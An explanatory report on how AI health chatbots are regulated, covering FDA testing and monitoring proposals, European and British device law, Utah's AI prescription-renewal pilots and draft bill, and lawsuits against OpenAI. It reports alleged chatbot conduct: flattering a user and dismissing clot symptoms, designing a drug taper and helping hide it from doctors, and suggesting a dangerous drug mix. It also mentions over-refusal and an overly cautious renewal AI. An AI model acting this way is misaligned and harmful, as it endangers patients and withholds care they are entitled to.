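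It would start with benchmarking, meaning large numbers of standardised tests that involve no patient care. The paper proposes ten areas, and the maker would choose those relevant to the product. Innolitics lists what each would cover. A test of recognising emergencies would measure how long the software takes to advise urgent care as symptoms develop, and whether it gives too much reassurance. Other tests would cover follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early, drug doses, and how well the software handles different dialects and levels of literacy. Refusing too many questions would count as a failure.

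The maker would have to test the final product as patients will use it, not just the underlying model. A company therefore couldn't use its best model's score to support a free chatbot that runs on a smaller model.

Benchmarks can't show everything about real use, so the maker would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. The FDA describes five ways to do this:

- running the software on past patients' messages;
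- running it alongside normal care with its answers hidden ("shadow deployment");
- having trained actors play patients;
- having clinicians judge its answers to real cases;
- carrying out a prospective study, which follows patients as they use it.

The FDA does not expect to require a prospective study every time. For questions without a single right answer, it suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with the median clinician. Whoever grades the answers, even an LLM, should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer.

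This plan would catch many of the errors that researchers have found in chatbots, but it could miss an important one. In the Oxford experiment, the AI often mentioned a relevant condition that the user then failed to choose. Running software on old messages can't reveal this problem because nobody has to act on the answer, and shadow deployment hides the answers completely. Testing with actors would work somewhat better, but they follow a script and know what their character has. For software that patients use alone, the FDA would need to test whether untrained people make the right decision after using it. The Oxford experiment showed that this doesn't require a large clinical trial.

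Lenz thinks the new terms may just rename verification and validation, which device makers already do. Her more basic criticism is that the FDA does not discuss how to write a specification for software that gives varying answers and may keep changing. Without a specification, a maker cannot say what counts as a pass.

### Monitoring after release

Post-market monitoring means tracking a product's errors and harms after release. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Crowell & Moring describes three possible parts of this monitoring: repeating the original benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for drift, a gradual fall in performance as the users, the data or the model change.

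Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before release captures one version of the product in one group of people, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy isn't neutral, because its clients would save money, but the argument is sound for software that changes every few months. Lenz doubts the FDA would go through with it. The agency's earlier guidance already allowed data collected after release to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept them.

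Emergencies are rare, so a random sample of conversations may include too few to show how often a chatbot undertriages them. Suppose clinicians review 1,000 random symptom conversations and 20 of them are emergencies. If the chatbot undertriages 10% of emergencies, the reviewers would expect to find two such errors, but there is a 12% chance that they would find none (0.9 to the power of 20). A useful programme would also have to seek out conversations with signs of an emergency.

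The reviewers would also see only what the patient typed, which was often incomplete in the Oxford transcripts. A clinician could rate the advice as reasonable for the message even if the patient had left out the symptom that mattered. To find such cases, the maker would have to ask users later what happened.

Updates are another difficulty, since a device maker may build its product on another company's model, which that company can change at any time. The FDA asks how makers should detect such changes, and whether they could describe planned changes in advance so that each one doesn't need a new review. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about training data, known failures and any commitment to give notice of updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications, but it would not authorise the model for any medical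 use.

Lenz expects that the ideas for monitoring after release might need new law, while the proposals for testing before release seem to fit existing processes. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, which state licensing law otherwise governs in the United States.

### Whether general chatbots are covered

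The paper probably doesn't cover most general-purpose chatbots, although it describes their behaviour well. According to Hall Render, it applies only to functions that already meet the legal definition of a device. Covington notes that the FDA acknowledges wide use of generative AI in healthcare but declines to identify which uses are devices. If the man's chatbot is not a device, the grid doesn't apply to it, however high chest pain ranks.

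Crowell & Moring nevertheless recommends that companies that have considered their tools outside the FDA's jurisdiction reassess that view, particularly for patient-facing products that give health information "even if framed as educational". Hall Render tells companies to consider the output users will realistically get from their software as well as the claims they make for it. Law firms benefit when clients feel they need advice, but a regulator that judges answers by their substance could well start to judge intended use the same way.

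Some researchers, including Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, treat general chatbots as a separate category. Stanford HAI did so in a joint reply to an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices. Before its November 2025 advisory meeting on digital mental health, the FDA wrote that the large models underneath these products "may not themselves be medical devices". Regulators could take a narrower approach and regulate a function when its maker builds or promotes it for questions about symptoms. A general assistant would then stay unregulated for most purposes, but a dedicated health feature that reads medical records and gives triage advice would need testing. This approach would not cover health conversations that people have elsewhere in the same chatbot.

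Clear rules may take a long time. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later.

### What commenters asked for in October 2026

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a news item from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that they came from patients, providers and medical technology firms.

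The American Medical Association wants oversight that is proportionate to risk, protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Provider groups are also lobbying to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026).

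The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that makers and reviewers place similar products in the same position. The Chamber wants the FDA to test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, because it thinks the word "competency" implies humanlike general ability. It also wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before applying the grid, and to confirm that using generative AI does not by itself make a function a device.

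The Chamber objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future clinic visit with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is fair, but the first tool is safer only if the visit takes place. A patient with no regular doctor may be the only person who reads the answer.

The Chamber also warns that if small differences in how the FDA categorises devices lead to very different burdens, makers will design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. This is a good argument, but it applies even more strongly to a boundary the Chamber wants to keep, the one between devices and other products, where the burden can fall from a full review to nothing.

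An earlier FDA request for comment on monitoring AI devices in use closed in December 2025. MedTech Dive reports that patients called for stronger reporting after release, while medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for the reporting. Device companies asked the FDA to rely on its existing rules.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the purpose the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions and promotional material. Its introductory text excludes software for wellbeing, and general-purpose software even when people use it in healthcare. A general chatbot with a disclaimer therefore avoids device status in Europe much as it does in America.

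Europe is stricter once a maker states a medical purpose. Rule 11 of the regulation puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. A notified body, an independent organisation that governments appoint to assess devices, must check it before sale. The software goes in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The heart disease app would probably be in class III. Even a simple symptom checker of the kind the FDA leaves alone can need an outside review in Europe.

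The EU's AI Act adds duties, such as risk management and human oversight, for AI medical devices that need a notified body's check. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 for medical devices, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have since backed the later date. The Act also lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, but again only if the provider intends them for that purpose. In December 2025 the Commission proposed changing the device regulation itself, which would move much software into lower risk classes.

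Britain still regulates medical devices under regulations from 2002, which are based on older European law. These let the makers of much diagnostic software declare their own products compliant. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, explained in a 2023 blog post that a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims. An LLM that a company develops or adapts for a medical purpose probably is one.

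In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, which took evidence until February 2026 and was due to recommend a new framework during the year. The commission could address general chatbots directly, but if Britain only tightens the rules for products whose makers acknowledge a medical purpose, companies will have more reason to deny one. Europe's strict Rule 11 already creates that incentive. OpenAI left the EU and Britain out of its January launch of ChatGPT Health, though it is unclear how much device law influenced that decision.

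### Reporting harm from products that are not devices

An American device maker that learns its product may have contributed to a death or serious injury must report it to the FDA, usually within 30 days. The agency publishes these reports, so researchers and rival companies can look for patterns. British and European device makers have similar duties, which Britain strengthened in June 2025. None of these duties applies to a chatbot that is not legally a medical device.

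American users can send the FDA a voluntary report, but the agency has little power over a product outside its jurisdiction. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that makes deceptive health claims, though it doesn't record medical injuries. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning published his case in a medical journal, where a reader of device reports would have had no reason to look.

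Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European AI Office, whether or not the law treats the model as a medical device. The Act defines serious incidents to include deaths and serious harm to someone's health, so the duty could in principle cover a death caused by a general chatbot's advice. But the developer would first have to find out about the death, and someone would have to connect it to the conversation.

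Companies could learn more, without any change in the law, by asking users what diagnosis they received. Google's SymptomAI study did this and got a usable diagnosis for about 9% of participants. A similar response would be far too incomplete to give a rate of harm. But with hundreds of millions of users, even a small share of replies could show which kinds of complaint go wrong most often.

Independent ratings would help users choose between products whether or not the law counts them as devices. The FDA asks in its paper whether qualified third parties could run benchmarks and maintain the test data. Innolitics hopes for a common exam that would let reviewers compare products directly. A consumer organisation or university could run a similar exam on the free versions of general chatbots, as the Mount Sinai researchers did for triage in ChatGPT Health. Whoever ran the exam would need to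 publish the rates of undertriage and overtriage together.

Such a rating should also include people who describe symptoms in their own words and then decide what to do. Paying about as many volunteers as the Oxford study did would cost a few thousand pounds, which is trivial for an AI company and affordable for a charity. The staff time would cost far more.

Part of the exam would have to stay secret. The FDA's paper warns that public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then only show that the model has seen the questions. The raters would also need to repeat the exam after major updates and give the date and version with each score. ChatGPT Health changed models between January and July 2026, so a rating from its launch would have been out of date before most Americans could use it.

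## Medical licences and trials of AI that prescribes

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical products, but each state decides who may practise medicine. A chatbot that is not regulated as a medical device could therefore still break state law if its answers amount to practising medicine without a licence.

### What a medical licence covers

Every state has a medical practice act, which defines the practice of medicine and forbids it without a licence. Utah's definition includes diagnosing, treating or prescribing for any human disease or condition, by any means. California also penalises unlicensed people for merely advertising that they practise.

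An applicant for a medical licence needs a medical degree and supervised hospital training, and must pass a three-part national exam. Most states also check for a criminal record. Once a doctor is licensed, a state medical board investigates complaints and can suspend or revoke the licence.

Medical licensing assumes a human applicant. Leading AI models would do well on the exam, but boards also consider years of supervised work, which show whether a new doctor can get a clear history from a confused patient. An AI has no such record, and its maker can't easily apply in its place because many states bar companies from practising medicine. *AI in Clinical Medicine*, a set of slides from the State of Utah, lists gaps in current rules, including the lack of any category for software that behaves like a supervised practitioner.

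### Where information becomes practice

Listing the symptoms of a heart attack on a website is not practising medicine, but hearing a man's symptoms and telling him he has indigestion arguably is, if the statute covers diagnosis by any means. A chatbot can do both in the same conversation, with no clear point where general information becomes diagnosis.

Read literally, these statutes would also cover a friend who says your rash looks like shingles. Authorities rarely pursue such cases and focus on people who pose as doctors or sell treatments. A free chatbot usually does neither, but it advises far more people than any friend could. Free speech law also makes it less certain that the statutes can be enforced against chatbots. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Texas had restricted the speech of Ronald Hines, a retired vet, when it disciplined him for advising pet owners by email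 without examining their animals. A chatbot company could try a similar defence, but it would first have to convince a court that an AI's answers count as protected speech. One lawsuit already accuses OpenAI of unlicensed practice.

The law is much clearer on prescribing, because a pharmacist needs authorisation from a licensed prescriber. Doctronic, a health technology company, needed Utah to set aside licensing law so that its AI could renew prescriptions. The resulting agreement doesn't cover the company's free chatbot, which operates without a waiver. People can use the chatbot anonymously, and it had handled more than 14 million chats by the time Doctronic applied to Utah. Doctronic describes it as a way to understand your health better, yet the application also cited a study by the company's own staff in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of 500 telehealth consultations.

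### What Utah allowed

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily relax state rules for a company. The office, the state's licensing division and the company Doctronic signed an agreement in October 2025, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. The text is in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

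The AI may issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed clinician has written. The agreement covers about 190 common drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The AI may not start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks whether the drug is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to the pharmacy. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it passes the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it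 to a doctor.

Utah's licensing division promised not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against the AI's prescription renewals, rather than giving the AI a licence. It also relaxed some telehealth rules and promised not to discipline Doctronic's doctors for unprofessional conduct if all they do is put their name on the prescription and rely on the AI. Patients keep their right to sue.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and the licensing standards for those physicians are "untouched". The claim about licensing standards is hard to reconcile with the promise not to discipline them. Once the AI sends renewals straight to pharmacies, the doctor named on the label may never have looked at the case.

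Doctors check less as the trial proceeds. In October 2026 Utah approved a second kind of trial, in which an AI from Nolla Health diagnoses mild acne and writes the first prescription for it. The starting price is $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The table compares the two trials.

| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla Health: first acne prescriptions |
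|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy | Two doctors approve each prescription before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Doctors review every renewal afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | Doctors review prescriptions afterwards, every week |
| 3 | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month | Doctors review at least 10% each month |

Doctronic was originally due to leave the first stage after 250 patients. The state later required 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs instead, so a good record with allergy tablets can't count towards blood thinners. Nolla's AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a rule that should have stopped it.

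Each month Doctronic has to report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who has a bleed six weeks later will probably go to a hospital and may never tell Doctronic, so the most serious harms could go unreported.

### The first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Out of 100 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 72, the first doctor would question six or seven of these, and about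 two would satisfy neither doctor. Reviewers thought the AI had been too cautious with about nine of the other 28.

The method behind the 97% figure favoured the AI. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they would have missed anything the patient forgot to mention. The sample was also small. The state has since arranged an independent review.

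After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is weak evidence that the AI is safe, because a doctor had approved every renewal. Outside testers found ways a determined user might misuse the system, though the office thinks its safeguards protect ordinary patients. The office says it has no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it planned to measure most of them in later stages. So nobody knows whether the trial is achieving its main aim, which is for patients to run out of their medicine less often.

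Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, says the company can tune the system to approve more requests. That would reduce needless referrals, but the system would probably also approve more renewals that a doctor would have stopped, just as triage tools that send fewer people to hospital tend to miss more emergencies.

### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

In a letter of 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for the trial's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each renewal is a new clinical decision, because the dose may need to change or a new drug may interact with the old one. It also argued that patients who keep renewing without assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years.

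Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, gave the example of blood thinners in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). These drugs become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. The AI asks about new symptoms and illnesses, but a patient with a slowly bleeding ulcer may not know they have anything to report.

Some members went further and called the trial essentially unlicensed practice, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). They also learned that a doctor can't opt out if a patient takes their prescription to Doctronic. That is awkward for a doctor who wrote a short prescription so that the patient would have to come back.

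The next day, Mark Steinagel, who heads the licensing division, and Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, rejected the board's call for an immediate halt. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that care already met the usual standard because doctors were still approving every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory. The doctors' approvals are a reason not to halt immediately, but the board was mainly worried about what happens when those approvals stop.

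Doctronic makes a better argument when it points out in its application that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a system that asks every patient about side effects could be safer than the usual practice, even if it falls short of a proper appointment. The trial could test this by comparing Doctronic's patients with similar patients who renew through their own clinics, but the review stages only compare the AI with doctors who read its notes.

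Access to records would make the comparison between the AI and the patient's usual doctor fairer, because the doctor may have last month's kidney results. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require that access. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later presentation to the medical board, lists better requirements on records and clearer terms on liability among the changes to the trial. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, had criticised the contract as murky about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries, TechTarget reported. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It now meets regularly with a working group from the board.

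The trial has moved slowly. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reported on 4 November that doctors were still authorising every request, although the original twelve months had ended in October. The state has also approved renewal trials by two more companies, Legion Health and August AI, and a physical therapy service from Expect Fitness.

### Utah's draft bill

On 24 November 2026 the AI office and Dave Shallenberger, a state representative, published a draft bill for the 2027 legislative session. It has no bill number yet, and the office calls it "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes its three classes of clinical AI:

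- An assistive system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, and a licensed clinician decides what to do.
- A directive system follows a protocol approved in advance and acts before any clinician has looked at the case.
- An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses, chooses treatments or writes prescriptions, and no clinician meaningfully reviews its decisions.

Review counts as meaningful only if a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output for the patient before the patient receives it, and has the authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, and review by someone with too many cases or too little time do not count. By this test, the second and third stages of the Doctronic trial have no meaningful review. Directive and autonomous systems could operate in Utah only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's, and no agreement could waive malpractice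 liability.

The draft divides responsibility according to how much a clinician was involved. A clinician who follows an AI's wrong suggestion would be legally presumed to have met the standard of care, unless signs could reasonably have revealed the error. That presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer. If a system acts before a clinician reviews its decision, whoever controls the system would count as a healthcare provider, including the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure it or switch it off. An injured patient could recover full damages from any one of them.

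Hospitals would have to record which version of each tool they run, which patients they use it on, who may act on its output and who hears about failures. They could not make using the tool a condition of employment.

Utah law already requires people who provide services in a licensed occupation to prominently disclose their use of generative AI in high-risk interactions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). Doctronic's agreement is more specific, requiring the company to tell patients, before discussing a renewal, that they are talking to an AI, how their data will be used and where to complain.

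The draft could greatly affect free chatbots. An app that tells a woman in Salt Lake City that her swollen leg is probably a clot, with no clinician involved, looks rather like an autonomous system that diagnoses. If a court agreed, the app could not lawfully operate in Utah without an agreement with the state. But its maker would reply that it offers information, not diagnosis, and it would again be unclear whether such apps count as diagnosing.

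### Laws against posing as a clinician

Some states have passed narrower laws about what an AI may call itself. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI developers and companies that deploy AI from using titles, letters or phrases that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. It applies to advertising and to the product's behaviour, and the state's professional licensing boards can enforce it. The law would prohibit a chatbot from introducing itself as "Dr Sarah", but not from giving the same advice while calling itself an AI.

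Illinois restricts AI therapy itself as well as the use of professional titles. Its law of August 2025 forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for paperwork but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy, so a general chatbot can avoid it much as a product can avoid medical device law by carrying a disclaimer. A 2025 Nevada law also bars AI companies from claiming that their products can provide mental health care.

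These laws deal with deception better than with bad advice, because a person who knows they are talking to software can still follow a wrong answer. The number of such laws is growing fast. By the end of July 2026, governors in 22 states had signed 33 bills on AI in healthcare, according to Tanner.

### Bills on AI prescribing

US Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act in January 2025. It would let an AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee. In July 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that state and federal laws still limited prescribing to licensed professionals.

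In October 2026, Senator Bill Cassidy released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act, which would have Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. Comments on the draft closed on 1 December. Payment may matter as much as permission, since a company with Medicare income would have less need to charge patients.

China's 2022 rules for online medical care require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription personally, and forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. They also bar AI from impersonating or replacing a doctor in a consultation. The rules govern online clinics and hospitals, so they have little effect on people who ask a general chatbot which medicine to buy.

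### A licence or a product approval

Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah was in effect "giving something that is not human a medical license". The state denies this, and its agreement covers one task for a limited time. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill that would create a real licence. The Cicero Institute, a policy group set up by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wrote it for state legislatures. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions in 2026 but did not pass them.

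Under the model bill, the company would hold the licence, and its AI could diagnose, triage and prescribe without human supervision. The company would start with a two-year provisional licence and get a full one when the AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state had not decided on an application within 90 days, the company would get the provisional licence automatically by swearing to its own claims. That seems reckless, because a board with one overworked reviewer would end up licensing AI it had no time to examine.

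Licensing has some advantages over approving a product. Regulators approve software for specified functions, while a doctor's licence covers whatever problem a patient brings, which is closer to how people use chatbots. The model bill would also create a provider–patient relationship, and with it legal duties that a product's maker doesn't normally have. Licensing boards are also used to judging conduct after the fact, case by case.

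The analogy with licensing doctors fails because an exam shows less about an AI than about a person. A person who passes a medical exam has almost certainly also learned to hold a conversation and notice distress. The same can't be assumed of an AI, and in the Oxford experiment, models with good exam scores gave their users little help. A fault in an AI reaches all its users until somebody corrects it, whereas a careless doctor harms only their own patients. An update can also replace the licensed AI with one that nobody has examined.

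Product regulation handles these problems better because regulators can require testing of a particular version and a new review when the version changes. It can also apply nationwide, whereas under licensing fifty boards would each examine the same software. But it does little to clarify who owes a patient care when the software makes a mistake.

In a presentation to its medical board, Utah sought help evaluating several models, including one that combines federal and state oversight. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor the AI through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would keep enforcing standards afterwards. Schweikert's bill also requires both levels of government to agree. This seems workable for a narrow task such as renewing a prescription for a blood pressure pill. It would be slow and expensive for an AI meant to answer any medical question,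 and the maker of a free chatbot has no reason to apply as long as it can offer much the same answers as information.

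## Who is liable when the advice is wrong

If a doctor's bad advice injures a patient, the patient can sue for malpractice. To win, the patient has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty, that the doctor fell below the standard of care, and that this caused the injury. The duty normally begins when the doctor accepts the person as a patient.

Malpractice law is hard to apply to free chatbots because no clinician is involved. Nobody has accepted the user as a patient, and courts have no established standard for how skilled the software should be. A hospital can be liable for mistakes by the doctors it employs, but a chatbot company has no doctor whose mistakes it could be liable for. A draft bill in Utah would treat whoever controls an autonomous medical AI as a healthcare provider.

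In California, an AI company outside malpractice law could have to pay more than a doctor who gave the same advice. The state caps what juries can award for pain and suffering in malpractice cases, at $470,000 in 2026 if the patient survived, but the cap protects only licensed providers.

### Claims that do not need a doctor

An injured user can still sue the company on other grounds. The table shows how the main claims work in California, where injured users and their families have sued OpenAI over medical advice.

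| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | Main difficulty with a free chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The chatbot is a product; it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits; the design caused the injury | A court may see the answers as information, which is not a product |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or could have known of the danger and did not warn adequately; a proper warning would have prevented the injury | Chatbots already carry a general warning |
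| Negligence | The company owed the user reasonable care and did not take it; this caused the injury | Nobody has settled what a careful AI company would do |
| Unlicensed practice | The company broke a licensing law that exists to prevent this kind of harm to this kind of person; the breach caused the injury | A court must first find that the AI practised medicine |
| Consumer protection | The company acted unlawfully, unfairly or deceptively; the plaintiff lost money or property | A free user has paid nothing |

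A claim that a product was badly designed can succeed even if the company was careful, so it matters whether a chatbot is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court in California ruled against two people who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. An AI company can argue that its chatbot also supplies only information. But the publisher had printed someone else's text, which was the same for every reader, whereas OpenAI built the system that composes each reply for a particular user.

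These product claims against chatbots first reached court in suits over suicides. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, discusses a November 2025 suit in which a family blames ChatGPT's upgrade to the GPT-4o model for the death of a 23-year-old. In an earlier suicide case against the companion service Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida allowed the family's product claims about the app's design but not those about the ideas it expressed. Lawyers in medical cases therefore have a reason to blame features such as flattery and memory as well as the wrong answer.

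California's courts also help plaintiffs by making the company prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury. OpenAI would then need evidence of how many people ChatGPT's medical advice helps and how many it harms, which nobody has published.

A drug company can usually meet its duty to warn by telling the doctor who prescribes the drug. When a patient uses a free chatbot without a doctor, the warning has to reach the patient and be clear enough to act on.

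### The lawsuits so far

The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes a July 2026 suit by Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, as reportedly the first over a general chatbot's medical advice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) covers a suit filed two months earlier, which alleges that ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects, to a student, Samuel Nelson, on the day he overdosed.

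The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure drug, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports their claim that she went from 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to none. They also allege that ChatGPT helped her hide this from her doctors.

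Wan died in February. According to the family's law firm, as cited in Colliander's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026), the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Such deaths also happen to people who take their medicine, so her parents will need experts to show that the taper probably caused her death. They have a plausible argument, because uncontrolled seizures are the main known risk factor. Her chat log should show whether she asked for help stopping the drug or ChatGPT first suggested it. The alleged secrecy would support the claim that the chatbot replaced her doctors, but OpenAI could answer that she chose to hide the taper from the people who could have stopped it.

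Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The suits are mostly about harm to children and rest on consumer protection law, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). Iowa also alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice. Its attorney general, Brenna Bird, accuses OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT is safe despite this, according to Carolino's *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (2026).

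The states have an easier task than Winters or the Wans in one respect. Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act applies whether or not the deception misled or damaged anyone, so the state need not prove that a particular answer injured a particular person. It must still show that OpenAI's statements about safety were deceptive. A company that promises little and gives a clear warning is harder to hold liable this way, even if its advice is just as bad.

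Responding to the states, spokesperson Drew Pusateri said OpenAI wants AI policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". About Winters, he said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, according to *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (ARY News/Reuters, 2026). He added that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem.

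No ruling on whether OpenAI is liable in any of these medical cases had been reported by early December 2026. In February, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped earlier suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco into one proceeding, so the suicide cases may well produce the first important decisions. In *AI in Health Care*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff advises businesses to improve their safeguards before such claims become settled law.

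### What Winters would have to prove

Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) is the most detailed account of any of these cases, but it gives only his side and quotes a selection of his messages.

Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, after two years of gut and prostate trouble that he felt doctors had dismissed. In June 2025 he started to have dizzy spells, including one while preaching on 8 June. Emergency staff examined him and found him stable. He alleges that GPT-4o then diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and praised him for resting in a recliner, where he spent most of the next five weeks. He alleges that it told him his condition would not be serious until he had eight to ten more episodes. When he reported a tender groin, it answered that this was "not something dangerous". On 13 July he went to hospital with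 massive blood clots in both lungs and nearly died.

For the design claim, Winters must show that GPT-4o was defective. His lawyers blame its flattering replies, its memory of his faith and illnesses, and its tendency to end replies by offering another plan. They argue that OpenAI could have built in a hard stop for medical danger, since ChatGPT already refuses some requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI has admitted that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o too agreeable. But it withdrew that update before his first dizzy spell, so he has to show that the version he used in June was still defective.

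His lawyers also cite the Mount Sinai triage test of ChatGPT Health. The test is weak evidence in his case, because Mount Sinai tested a different model half a year after his embolism.

Parts of the complaint seem to come from the suicide cases. The design claim refers to "delusional and conspiratorial convictions during a mental health crisis", which doesn't describe what happened to Winters. Several claims also rely on California statutes about people who have died. His lawyers can correct these errors, but OpenAI will probably attack them first.

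The chat log is the most important evidence of what the AI advised and how much he relied on that advice. The table lists each thing he has to prove and what the complaint contains about it.

| Point to prove | What helps Winters | What hurts him |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was dangerous | The reply about his groin, and detailed schedules for supplements and prescription drugs | An October 2024 reply told him to consult a healthcare provider, and one in June 2025 mentioned a neurologist |
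| He relied on it | He asked many times whether he was right to avoid medical care | He had bought into a diagnosis he could have checked, and his wife is a nurse |
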